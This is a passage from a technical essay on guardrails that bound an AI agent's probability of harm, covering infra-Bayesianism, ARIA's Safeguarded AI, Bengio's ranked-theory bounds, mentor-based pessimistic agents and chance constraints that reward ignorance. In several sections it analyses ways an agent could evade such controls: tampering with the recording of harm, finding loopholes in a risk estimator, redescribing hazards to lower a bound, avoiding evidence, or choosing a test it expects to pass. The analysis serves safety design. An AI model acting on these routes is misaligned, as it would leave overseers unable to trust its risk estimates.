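where r is the immediate reward, γ discounts the future and the sum runs over possible next states s′. The agent can work backwards one step at a time, and at no point will it want to leave the plan.

But choosing the probability independently at each step can exaggerate the danger. Suppose the agent drains the reservoir if there is a storm tonight, and a town then runs short of water if tomorrow night is calm. If the chance of a storm, p, is unknown but the same on both nights, the probability of a shortage is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. If the chance can differ between nights, it might be 50% tonight and 10% tomorrow, which raises the probability of a shortage to 45%. A rectangular set allows this variation, so it is appropriate when the agent faces an opponent or conditions with no stable pattern, but too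 pessimistic when the quantity is fixed but unknown.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as building on imprecise probability to handle misspecified models. An agent is far simpler than the world it acts in, so none of the hypotheses it can compute with will describe that world exactly, though some may be true partial descriptions.

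*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) formalises this idea. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a a closed convex set M(a) of distributions over what the agent might observe. On each round, the environment can choose any distribution in M(a), even maliciously and in response to the agent's past behaviour. The hypothesis is true as long as the environment always chooses from these sets, so several hypotheses can be true at once. In one example, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly accurately, but it has only a set of distributions for how people behave.

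For the reservoir, a hypothesis might be that the forecast error exceeds 50 cm on at most 2% of nights. This doesn't specify how large those errors are, so the storm mixture for which the normal model failed can satisfy it.

If f(a) is the lowest expected reward of action a under M, the hypothesis guarantees the agent max f(a) per round. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this guarantee:

regret over T rounds = T · max f(a) − expected total reward

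They take the worst environment that M allows. If regret grows more slowly than T for every hypothesis, the agent's average reward eventually approaches or exceeds the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of length H, the proven regret bound over T episodes is about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

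Appel and Kosoy's proof also has to bound an estimator's optimism separately from its inaccuracy. In ordinary learning theory, an estimator whose predictions are accurate enough can't overstate rewards by much in total. They point out that this fails when hypotheses are sets. An estimator that averages past outcomes can then keep overstating the reward by a constant amount per round. To get both bounds, they use an estimator that imitates a prediction market.

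The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It can still have an ordinary prior over hypotheses, and that prior can determine whether an action meets a risk limit, so the question of whose probability counts now applies to the hypotheses instead of the events. Suppose the chance of harm is at most 0.5% under one hypothesis and at most 8% under another. With weights of 90% and 10%, the combined upper probability is 1.25%, which exceeds a 1% limit. With weights of 95% and 5%, it is about 0.9%, which is within the limit.

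*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. Its update rule handles the urn without enlarging the set. Each distribution carries an extra number for the value of outcomes that observation has ruled out. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it adds what its bet would have won on yellow, 2/3 − x, to each distribution's value. Staying with "black or yellow" is worth x + (2/3 − x), which is 2/3 for every x. Switching to "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x), which might be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore keeps its bet and still uses the fact that 30 balls are red, but its choice depends on an outcome that it knows did not occur.

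Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on a choice between two slot-machine arms, which pay 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%. The agent does not know which arm is better. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents had a prior for it. All agents below always chose the arm that looked best to them at the time:

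| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap without the right prior, but in mostly safe worlds it gave up nearly all the extra reward from the better arm. However, the comparison puts the Bayesian agent at a disadvantage. The regret figures imply that the trap goes off on about 1% of pulls, so pulling the better arm in a risky world loses about 9.3 on average. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better should therefore avoid that arm whenever the agent's probability of a risky world is above about 4%. With a prior of 10%, the agent would have been just as badly wrong about mostly risky worlds,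 but it would still have been cautious. The experiment shows the danger of a very confident prior more than a general advantage of sets of probabilities over single ones.

In another test, Aryal and colleagues let each arm's chance of paying out change at every step, between 30% and 70% for the first arm and between 40% and 80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a payout, even if the first has paid better for a long time. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its chance of paying out. An agent with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also choose the second arm.

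The implementation covers only small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no planning over several steps, but the theory extends to longer plans. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes "supra-MDPs", decision processes whose transitions are credal sets, and an algorithm that finds an optimal policy for them over a finite number of steps. Supra-MDPs let an agent merge detailed states into coarser ones and still have a guarantee for the detailed process.

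### Guaranteed Safe AI and Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model of a Guaranteed Safe AI system to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Their main example of Knightian uncertainty is human behaviour. An accurate model of a person would be too complex for anyone to inspect, so they suggest that the world model list a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier must then show that the safety specification holds for every combination of these behaviours. The wider the sets are, the less the agent can do, so a self-driving car could not move if its world model allowed any driver to swerve at any moment.

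The highest level on their scale of world models requires the specification to hold in every possible world. That is feasible for some properties of software, such as a program never writing outside its own memory, but the same requirement would rule out storing water in a reservoir.

Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This last argument seems weaker, because an agent can cause harm, such as flooding a valley, even if its model of the river is poor.

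Allowing for model errors can also use up the whole limit, because the chance of error accumulates over many steps, as repeated risks do. Under a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, the assurance that a policy proved safe in the model is really safe falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping that assurance at 99% requires an error probability below about 0.001% per step, and someone has to justify that figure.

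The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, took up the approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple's 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only within verified limits, in settings such as electricity grids. The programme has since moved away from that aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had dropped its machine-learning track because general AI models would probably soon have many of the required abilities. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, it also cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director.

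In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann still wants one mathematical framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and lists imprecise probabilistic models among the next steps. Specifications could still limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The plan is to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, although the programme is due to end in 2027.

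ARIA also paid for some work on infra-Bayesianism. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", as closed, while several formal verification projects were still active. Kosoy's research group is small. Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher in an undated appeal in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, but raised nothing.

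## Can a learning agent bound the true risk?

Someone had to decide how wide to make the sets described so far, and those sets give no protection if they leave out the truth. Bengio and colleagues, who compared several guardrails in a simulated game, instead derive a set from the agent's own posterior. They ask whether the agent can calculate a figure that the true probability of harm is unlikely to exceed, without knowing which of its theories about the world is true.

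The argument begins with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the available data, and one of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the chance of harm, the majority can outweigh a correct warning. If it adopts the highest estimate, the true chance cannot be higher, because the correct member's estimate is among those considered. In practice, some theories are much less plausible than others, and for any action, someone in a large enough committee will predict disaster. The agent therefore needs a rule for leaving theories out.

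### Independent observations

Suppose first that the observations are independent and come from a process that never changes. The agent has a countable list of theories, and it gives the true one a prior probability above zero. For a proposed action, the agent multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of observations, the true probability of harm never exceeds the probability of harm under this cautious theory.

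The proof multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory with a lower posterior can have a larger product only if its probability of harm is higher.

The theorem doesn't say how many observations are enough. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the agent could get the exact risk by using the most probable theory instead of the product rule. The product rule can help before then if the true theory is at least as probable as the cautious one, but the agent can't check that.

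### Observations that depend on the agent

A learning agent's actions influence its data, so its observations are not independent and its posterior may never converge on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior probability of the true theory is still unlikely ever to fall very far.

Let w be that posterior today. The true theory gives the next observation z a probability q(z), and the agent's average over all its theories gives it m(z). Bayes' rule changes w to w·q(z)/m(z), so 1/w becomes (1/w)·m(z)/q(z). Because z really occurs with probability q(z), the expected new value of 1/w is

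Σ q(z) · (1/w) · m(z)/q(z) = (1/w) Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w

A quantity that never rises on average is a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, people could expect a profit by buying it and selling at that point. Ville's inequality makes this argument exact. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of 1% and δ = 5%, the floor is 0.05%.

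In general, this floor can't be improved. Suppose the true theory gives a 5% chance of a storm on the first night, a rival gives 100%, and the two agree about every later night. If the true theory starts with a small prior and the storm comes, its probability falls to about a twentieth of that prior, and no later observation can restore it.

To use this result, the agent ranks its theories from most to least probable. It keeps the n-th theory if

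P(n) ≥ α · [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)]

where P(n) is the theory's posterior. In words, the theory must hold at least a share α of the posterior mass of all theories ranked at or above it. Let P(i\*) be the prior of the true theory. If α < δP(i\*), the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ, because its posterior stays above α and the sum in brackets never exceeds 1. The highest probability of harm on the list is then an upper bound on the true probability.

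The same probability 1 − δ covers every time step and every possible action. In the earlier example, an agent compared 200 plans and about 32 unsafe ones passed by luck. With this bound, as long as the true theory is on the list, no plan whose true risk exceeds the limit can pass, however many plans the agent compares.

### A worked example

Suppose the reservoir agent has five theories about a plan:

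| Theory | Posterior | Share of the mass ranked at or above it | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.2% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| C | 9% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| D | 0.99% | 0.99% | 30% |
| E | 0.01% | 0.01% | 90% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.65%, so the plan passes a 1% limit. With α = 0.05, the agent keeps A, B and C, and the plan still passes because the cautious bound is 0.8%. With α = 0.0005, the agent also keeps D, which raises the bound to 30%, so the plan fails. The product rule for independent observations also selects D.

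At 95% confidence, α = 0.0005 is small enough if the true theory had a prior above 1%. Setting α = 0.05 gives no guarantee at that confidence, because the prior would have to be above 100%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no ranking. It divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δP(i\*). With a prior of 1% and δ = 5%, the bound is 594% in this example, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

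An operator who cares about the total chance of harm must also count δ, because the bound may fail every night in the unlucky cases. If the operator wants the total below 1% and sets δ to 0.5%, then α must be below 0.00005 for a prior of 1%. The list then includes theory E, and the bound is 90%.

### The exploding bandit

The simulated game is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms has some of ten possible features. Its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and random noise changes each payout. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. A payout above roughly the average reward expected from the best arm causes an explosion, which ends the episode, so arms with higher average rewards are also more dangerous.

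Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. They tested guardrails based on the true probability of harm, the posterior average, the product rule and the ranked list. If a guardrail rejected every arm, the episode ended.

The results for the ranked list depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more by taking these risks, but at the loosest limit, 10% per step, explosions ended so many episodes early that its reward began to fall. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes a little better or worse. The product rule was about as cautious as a very small α, although the observations in this game were not independent.

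Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an α above about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. In a separate test without a guardrail or explosions, the bound at larger values of α was at least as high as the true probability far more often than the theorem guarantees. This overall rate was misleading because it came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually made the bound too low.

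This is probably because a large α leaves only one or two theories on the list. If the leading theory is wrong, its risk estimate for an unusually dangerous arm will tend to be too close to the average. An operator who tests such a guardrail should therefore check its estimates for dangerous actions separately.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The ranked list screens actions that another system proposes. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier built similar caution into the agent itself. Their idealised agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1. At each step it selects world models from most to least probable until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With the posteriors in the table, β = 95% would include A, B and C, and β =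 99.9% would add D.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so a mentor sometimes acts in the agent's place. The mentor can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. To decide when to hand over control, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and calculates the reward the mentor would earn under them. It hands over if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero.

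Their safety guarantee requires no definition of harm. It applies to any event that has never happened, such as water standing within 20 cm of the top of the dam, provided that a program can recognise the event within certain limits on time and memory. The agent's models then include one that matches the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.

Before the event happens, the twin predicts every observation exactly as well as the true model, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant. The supermartingale argument makes it unlikely that the true model's posterior will collapse, and the same then holds for the twin. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays in the set and gives any plan that causes the event a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose another plan or ask the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the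 mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / (prior of the twin)

If the twin's prior is one in 100,000, then 95% confidence requires β = 99.99995%.

The guarantee covers harmless events too. If nobody has ever filled the reservoir above a certain level, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first, even if that level is safe. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between one action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of ½. The agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time, however high β is.

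Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result with a simpler agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and may have a lot to lose. It hands over to a mentor whenever the value it expects is −1 or lower. It also does so at random times, less and less often, to learn.

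If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. It therefore hands over whenever q is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, this threshold is 0.1%, so the rule works much like a risk limit on permanent disaster.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. The L that their proof requires doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, theirs does not get weaker when the true environment is complex. They also show how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. But nobody can compute this agent exactly, and it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

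### When the truth has no prior weight

All these guarantees require the true theory to have a prior above zero. In a misspecified model, the true theory has a prior of zero, so the floor of δ times that prior is also zero.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, both of which say the coin is biased. If one theory puts the chance of heads at 90% and the other at 10%, each toss multiplies the odds between them by nine in one direction or the other, so the agent's confidence swings back and forth forever. If heads means harm, the true risk is 50%. But whenever tails lead heads by four, the posterior of the 90% theory is only 0.015%. With α = 0.0005, the agent drops that theory and calculates a bound of 10%.

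The reservoir agent that assumes normal forecast errors has the same problem. Suppose its theories are normal distributions with σ values one millimetre apart, and it has 1,000 nights of records from the river with occasional storms. σ = 11.4 cm fits the records best, and with α = 0.0005 the list typically extends up to about 12.3 cm. For a margin of 46 cm, the cautious bound is about 0.01% a night, but the true risk is 0.25%, because the bound allows for uncertainty about σ but not for the storms.

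A broader list of theories is the obvious remedy. Bengio assumes "a sufficiently broad prior" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, and Cohen and Hutter's theory can accommodate every world model that a program could generate. But a broader list leaves less prior weight for each theory. If the prior halves with each bit needed to describe a theory, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α has to be smaller still. The list then has room for a huge number of theories, some of which may predict harm from safe actions however much data the agent collects. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether anyone can limit this excess caution, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

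A mentor could also act for the agent during an initial period. Cohen and Hutter note that the posterior at the end of this period can serve as the new prior, which could give the true theory much more weight. If its weight reached 60%, an α just below 0.03 would be enough for 95% confidence. But supervised data only help to separate theories whose predictions differ during that period. For example, data from a season without storms would do little to separate theories that disagree about how high the water rises in a storm.

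Bengio also argues that more computing power would make such guardrails safer, because it would bring their estimates closer to the exact Bayesian posterior. But if the model is misspecified, even the exact posterior can be far from the truth.

### Choosing α and the prior

Nobody can check the condition α < δP(i\*) directly, because P(i\*) is the prior of the true theory and nobody knows which theory that is. A designer could decide that any theory worth protecting against has a prior of at least 1%, and set α below 0.01δ. The guarantee then covers only theories with at least that prior.

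The bound also depends on how detailed the theories are. Suppose someone replaces theory D in the table with 25 more detailed versions, which divide its posterior equally and all give a 30% chance of harm. Each has a posterior of about 0.04%, so with α = 0.0005 none of them stays on the list. The bound falls from 30% to 0.8% and the plan passes, although the agent's average estimate of the risk hasn't changed. To keep the original protection, the designer would have to lower α by a factor of about 25. An agent or developer that wanted to lower the bound could do so by describing the dangerous possibilities in more detail.

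### When harm goes unrecorded

Even a correct and generous prior may not settle whether the agent has learned to predict harm or the recording of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories, one in which H means that harm occurred and another in which it means that harm was recorded. While the recording process works, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their posteriors. Their predictions differ only for actions that would make the record wrong.

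Moving the probes at Taum Sauk was an action of this kind. Suppose raising a reservoir's probes would create a 5% chance of overtopping each night, but the raised probes would never record it. If the agent assigns 90% probability to the "recorded" theory and 10% to the "occurred" theory, its average estimate of the risk is 0.5%, so a 1% limit would allow the move. With both theories on the list, the cautious bound is 5%, so the same limit would forbid it.

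This protection works only until the first failure, after which the records no longer follow the "occurred" theory. In the example, 150 nights without a recorded overtopping would reduce that theory's posterior from 10% to about 0.005%. With α = 0.0005, it would drop off the list, leaving only the theory under which nothing bad is happening. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent could try to avoid the first act of tampering, provided the "occurred" theory counts tampering itself as harm.

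### Loopholes in the estimator

The proofs also assume exact posteriors. For complex theories, a neural network would have to approximate them, and Bengio and colleagues expect the ranked list to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. They leave open how to make sure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Exact bounds remove the optimizer's curse, but approximate ones can bring it back if the network understates the risk of even a few plans. Accordingly, a forum post about the paper by Bengio and colleagues describes the paper's goal as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to a formal proof of safety.

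### From the true risk back to the posterior

A follow-up from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, focuses on the estimator. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that only predicts and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. A guardrail uses the system's predictions to compare the log-odds of harm, ln[p/(1 − p)], from releasing an answer with those from withholding it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more.

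This rule limits the increase in risk, not the risk itself. It treats a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% the same as a rise from 1% to 9.2%. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe default, which may not hold if someone needs a flood warning.

The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk of harm too much despite the guardrail. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training loss, multiplied by how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards them. But they acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly. Tests alone could not show that dangerous predictors are rare, though they could show that they are common.

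The theorem also measures danger with the Bayesian posterior rather than the true distribution. It does not cover an honest predictor that underestimates a hazard for lack of data. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question, so the theorem does not bound the true risk.

The training data distinguish between a fact and someone's claim about it, which addresses part of the recording problem. "The operator reported no overtopping" and "no water overtopped the dam" are separate entries. But direct measurements count as facts, so if a moved probe's reading is recorded as the water level, the predictor will still learn something false.

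An estimate can also change the risk it describes. If the agent reports a high chance of flooding, people may leave the valley, which lowers the chance of harm. Several answers may each prove correct once people react to them, which would let a predictor choose the outcome it prefers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that the predictor report a credal set determined by a fixed rule, so that it cannot make this choice.

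## When does a risk limit reward ignorance?

An agent partly controls its own evidence, because it decides what to measure, which simulations to run and when to stop testing. Under a risk limit, it can do better by not gathering evidence, even if it calculates every probability correctly and no reward has distorted its estimates.

### Why free information is normally welcome

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule always prefers to collect free evidence before deciding. After seeing the evidence, the agent can still take the action it would have taken without it. It switches only if another action now has a higher expected utility, so it cannot expect to lose by looking. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a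 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

The same argument can be shown on a graph. Let V(p) be the highest expected payoff available when the probability of harm is p. The expected payoff of each action is a straight line in p, and V is the highest of these lines at each p, so V is convex. Evidence can raise or lower p, but the possible posteriors average to the prior. Because V is convex, its average over those posteriors is never below its value at the prior.

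The first step fails under a limit on the posterior probability, because after an alarming observation the agent is no longer allowed to take the action it would have taken in ignorance. At p = ε, V drops from the plan's payoff to that of the next best option, so it is no longer convex.

### Blau's dilemma

Suppose a plan has a reward of 10 and a 1% risk of harm, doing nothing has a reward of 0, and the risk limit is 1%. The reward doesn't include the harm, because the limit is meant to control it. Without further information, the agent carries out the plan and gets 10.

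Now someone offers the agent a free and perfect forecast. In 99% of cases it shows that the plan is safe. In the other 1% it shows that harm is certain, and the agent must abstain. Looking at the forecast lowers the expected payoff to 9.9, so the agent prefers not to look.

Operations researchers call the gain from a perfect forecast the expected value of perfect information, EVPI, and the gain from an imperfect one the expected value of sample information, EVSI. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of a chance-constrained problem in which

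0 > EVSI > EVPI

Perfect and imperfect information both lower the expected value of the plan above, and perfect information lowers it more. If an imperfect forecast detects half of the harmful cases and never gives a false alarm, the agent abstains 0.5% of the time and its expected value is 9.95. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is therefore −0.05, compared with −0.1 for perfect information (EVPI).

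But an imperfect forecast can also be much worse than a perfect one. Suppose it identifies one case in a hundred as completely safe and gives no information about the rest. The risk in the other 99 cases rises to 1.01%, which is above the limit, so the agent has to abstain in all of them. The forecast therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff from 10 to 0.1.

An agent that dislikes the harm has less reason to avoid information, but it may still have some. If the agent valued the harm at −100, going ahead without a forecast would be worth 9. The agent would welcome the perfect forecast, which raises this to 9.9 by letting it abstain when the harm is certain. It would still avoid the forecast that clears one case in a hundred, because the limit would then rule out a 1.01% risk that the agent considers well worth taking. The agent would itself reject every risk above 1% only if it valued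 the harm at −1,000 or worse, and in that case no free forecast could make it worse off.

Weak evidence does this much damage only when the estimated risk is already close to the limit, as it often will be for agents that gain from taking more risk.

The loss is greatest for plans that the agent can only accept or reject. If it can adjust the plan, information often helps. In the earlier storm example, suppose the agent knows the true mix of ordinary and stormy nights. Under a limit of 1% a night, it must leave 25.8 cm of free height every night if it can't tell which nights will be stormy. With a reliable storm forecast, it leaves 23.3 cm on ordinary nights and 93 cm on stormy ones, an average of 24.7 cm. Under a limit of 1% a year, the forecast reduces the average from about 1.2 m to 43 cm.

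### The dispute over the dilemma

Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They presented the dilemma as something Blau believed in and complained that Blau had hinted at wider philosophical objections without working them out.

The argument lasted more than a decade. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson compared chance constraints with models in which the planner pays for corrective action afterwards. They judged chance-constrained programming seriously deficient as a modelling technique. Charnes and Cooper replied in 1983 that their critics had analysed their own simple example incorrectly. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan, Morris and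 Thompson called this criticism tangential and kept their conclusions.

A second exchange dealt with the value of information. Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) let the planner draw a sample before deciding and gave the problem a utility function, under which information did not have negative value. LaValle objected in a 1987 response that the new problem was not equivalent to the chance-constrained one, so it could not refute examples like Blau's. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) offered a counterexample to LaValle's reasoning. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) re-examined the exchange, using one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

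The plan worth 10 suggests why a utility function can't settle the matter. If a penalty of 1,000 for the harm replaces the limit, free information never hurts. But the agent will then accept a 4% risk of harm for a plan worth 50, which an operator who sets a 1% limit wants to forbid. Unless the agent would avoid such risks without the limit, an operator who insists on the limit for every posterior has to accept that the agent will prefer not to see some evidence.

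### A manager who would rather not inspect

Engineers face the same incentive when a regulator limits the probability of damage or failure. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) models the manager of a component that can be intact, damaged or failed. In each period, an intact component has a 4% chance of becoming damaged, and a damaged one has a 12% chance of failing. Everyone can see a failure, but the only evidence of damage comes from a noisy sensor.

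A failure costs 1. A repair costs the manager 0.5 but society only 0.25, so the regulator wants repairs sooner than the manager does. The best rule for society is to repair once the probability of damage exceeds 35%, while the manager alone would wait until about 60%. The manager shares all evidence with the regulator, so it can't hide a bad reading, but it can choose not to take readings.

Just below 35%, a single free reading is worth about −0.08 to the manager, a loss equal to 8% of the cost of a failure. A sensor that keeps giving free readings is worth −0.16 on average. Just above 35%, the value becomes positive, and even a very noisy reading is worth a lot to the manager because it might bring the estimate back under the limit and remove the duty to repair. Li and Pozzi also show that whenever a rule makes the value function lose the shape that guarantees a benefit from information,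 there is some belief and some signal for which free information does harm.

Without the sensor, the probability of damage in a component that has not failed climbs toward one third and never reaches 35%, so the rule never forces the manager to repair anything before it fails. Installing the sensor makes forced repairs possible, including some that the manager considers premature.

Li and Pozzi suggest a flexible rule. If readings will also be available in future, society can wait longer, and its best threshold rises to 44% with the noisy sensor and 52% with one three times as precise. A manager who installs a sensor then faces a threshold closer to the one they would have chosen, so they have less reason to avoid installing one. The rule works for a component that deteriorates slowly, because later readings can still give a warning, but it would not justify a looser limit for an AI agent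 about to do something irreversible.

### One limit for the whole policy

Evidence hurts these agents because it takes away a plan that they could have carried out in ignorance. An operator can prevent this by applying the limit only once, before any evidence arrives, to the agent's whole policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action after each possible observation:

P(H | policy) ≤ ε, where P is the prior

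If the agent carries out the 1% plan whatever the forecast shows, its policy has a risk of 1%. That policy therefore remains available, and the agent loses nothing by looking at the forecast.

Chance constraints began with a similar idea. Charnes, Raike and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, treat a chance constraint as a policy that should hold almost all the time, and the planner's task as choosing decision rules that satisfy it. When planning over several periods, planners have used both "total" constraints, which average over everything uncertain at the start, and "conditional" constraints, which apply again given what has happened so far.

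With a limit on the policy, however, the agent may go ahead even when the perfect forecast shows that harm is certain. The operator meant the 1% as a tolerance for bad luck, but the agent can use it to take actions it knows will cause harm.

Suppose the plan is harmful in 3% of cases and the risk limit is 1%. Without a forecast, the plan is forbidden whether the limit applies to every posterior or to the policy. With a perfect forecast and a limit on every posterior, the agent carries out the plan in the 97% of cases where it is safe and harms nobody. If the limit applies to the policy, the agent also carries out the plan in one third of the harmful cases. Its expected payoff rises from 9.7 to 9.8, and it knowingly causes harm in 1% of all cases.

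Before the forecast, people at risk might see little difference between this agent and one that causes harm 1% of the time through ignorance. After the forecast, the agent knows that the people below the dam will be flooded and could prevent it by giving up a payoff of 10. Few operators would want to defend letting the flooding happen on the grounds that the agent still had some of its risk allowance left.

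One compromise is to limit the policy's risk to 1% and forbid any action whose posterior risk exceeds a higher cap, say 10%. Because the posterior must average 1%, it can exceed 10% in fewer than one case in ten, so the agent can lose at most 1 from any forecast. The agent used to lose 9.9 from the forecast that cleared one case in a hundred. It now loses nothing from that forecast, because the posterior of 1.01% in the other cases is far below the cap. It still loses 0.1 from the perfect forecast, so a small reward for ignorance remains as long as the operator forbids actions that are certain to cause harm.

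### Choosing a test that will pass

If a plan's risk starts above the limit, the agent needs reassuring evidence before it can go ahead, so ignorance doesn't help it. It gains most from a test that provides just enough reassurance to bring the risk down to the limit.

Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the limit is 5%. With a perfect test, the agent may proceed 90% of the time, and all harm is prevented. Suppose the agent can instead choose a test that passes every harmless plan and 47% of harmful ones. The plan then passes 94.7% of the time (90% plus 47% of 10%). After a pass, the probability of harm is 4.7/94.7, just under 5%, so the agent may proceed. After a failure, the probability is 100%. Every posterior is correct, yet the plan goes ahead more often than with the perfect test.

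Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor and a judge. Both believe there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge wants a just verdict and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, hears its true result and draws the right conclusion from it. The prosecutor gains only because the judge's decision changes abruptly at 50%, as an agent's permission to act does at a risk limit.

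For a plan with a prior risk p above the limit, the highest possible pass rate is

(1 − p)/(1 − ε)

With p = 10% and ε = 5%, this is 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%.

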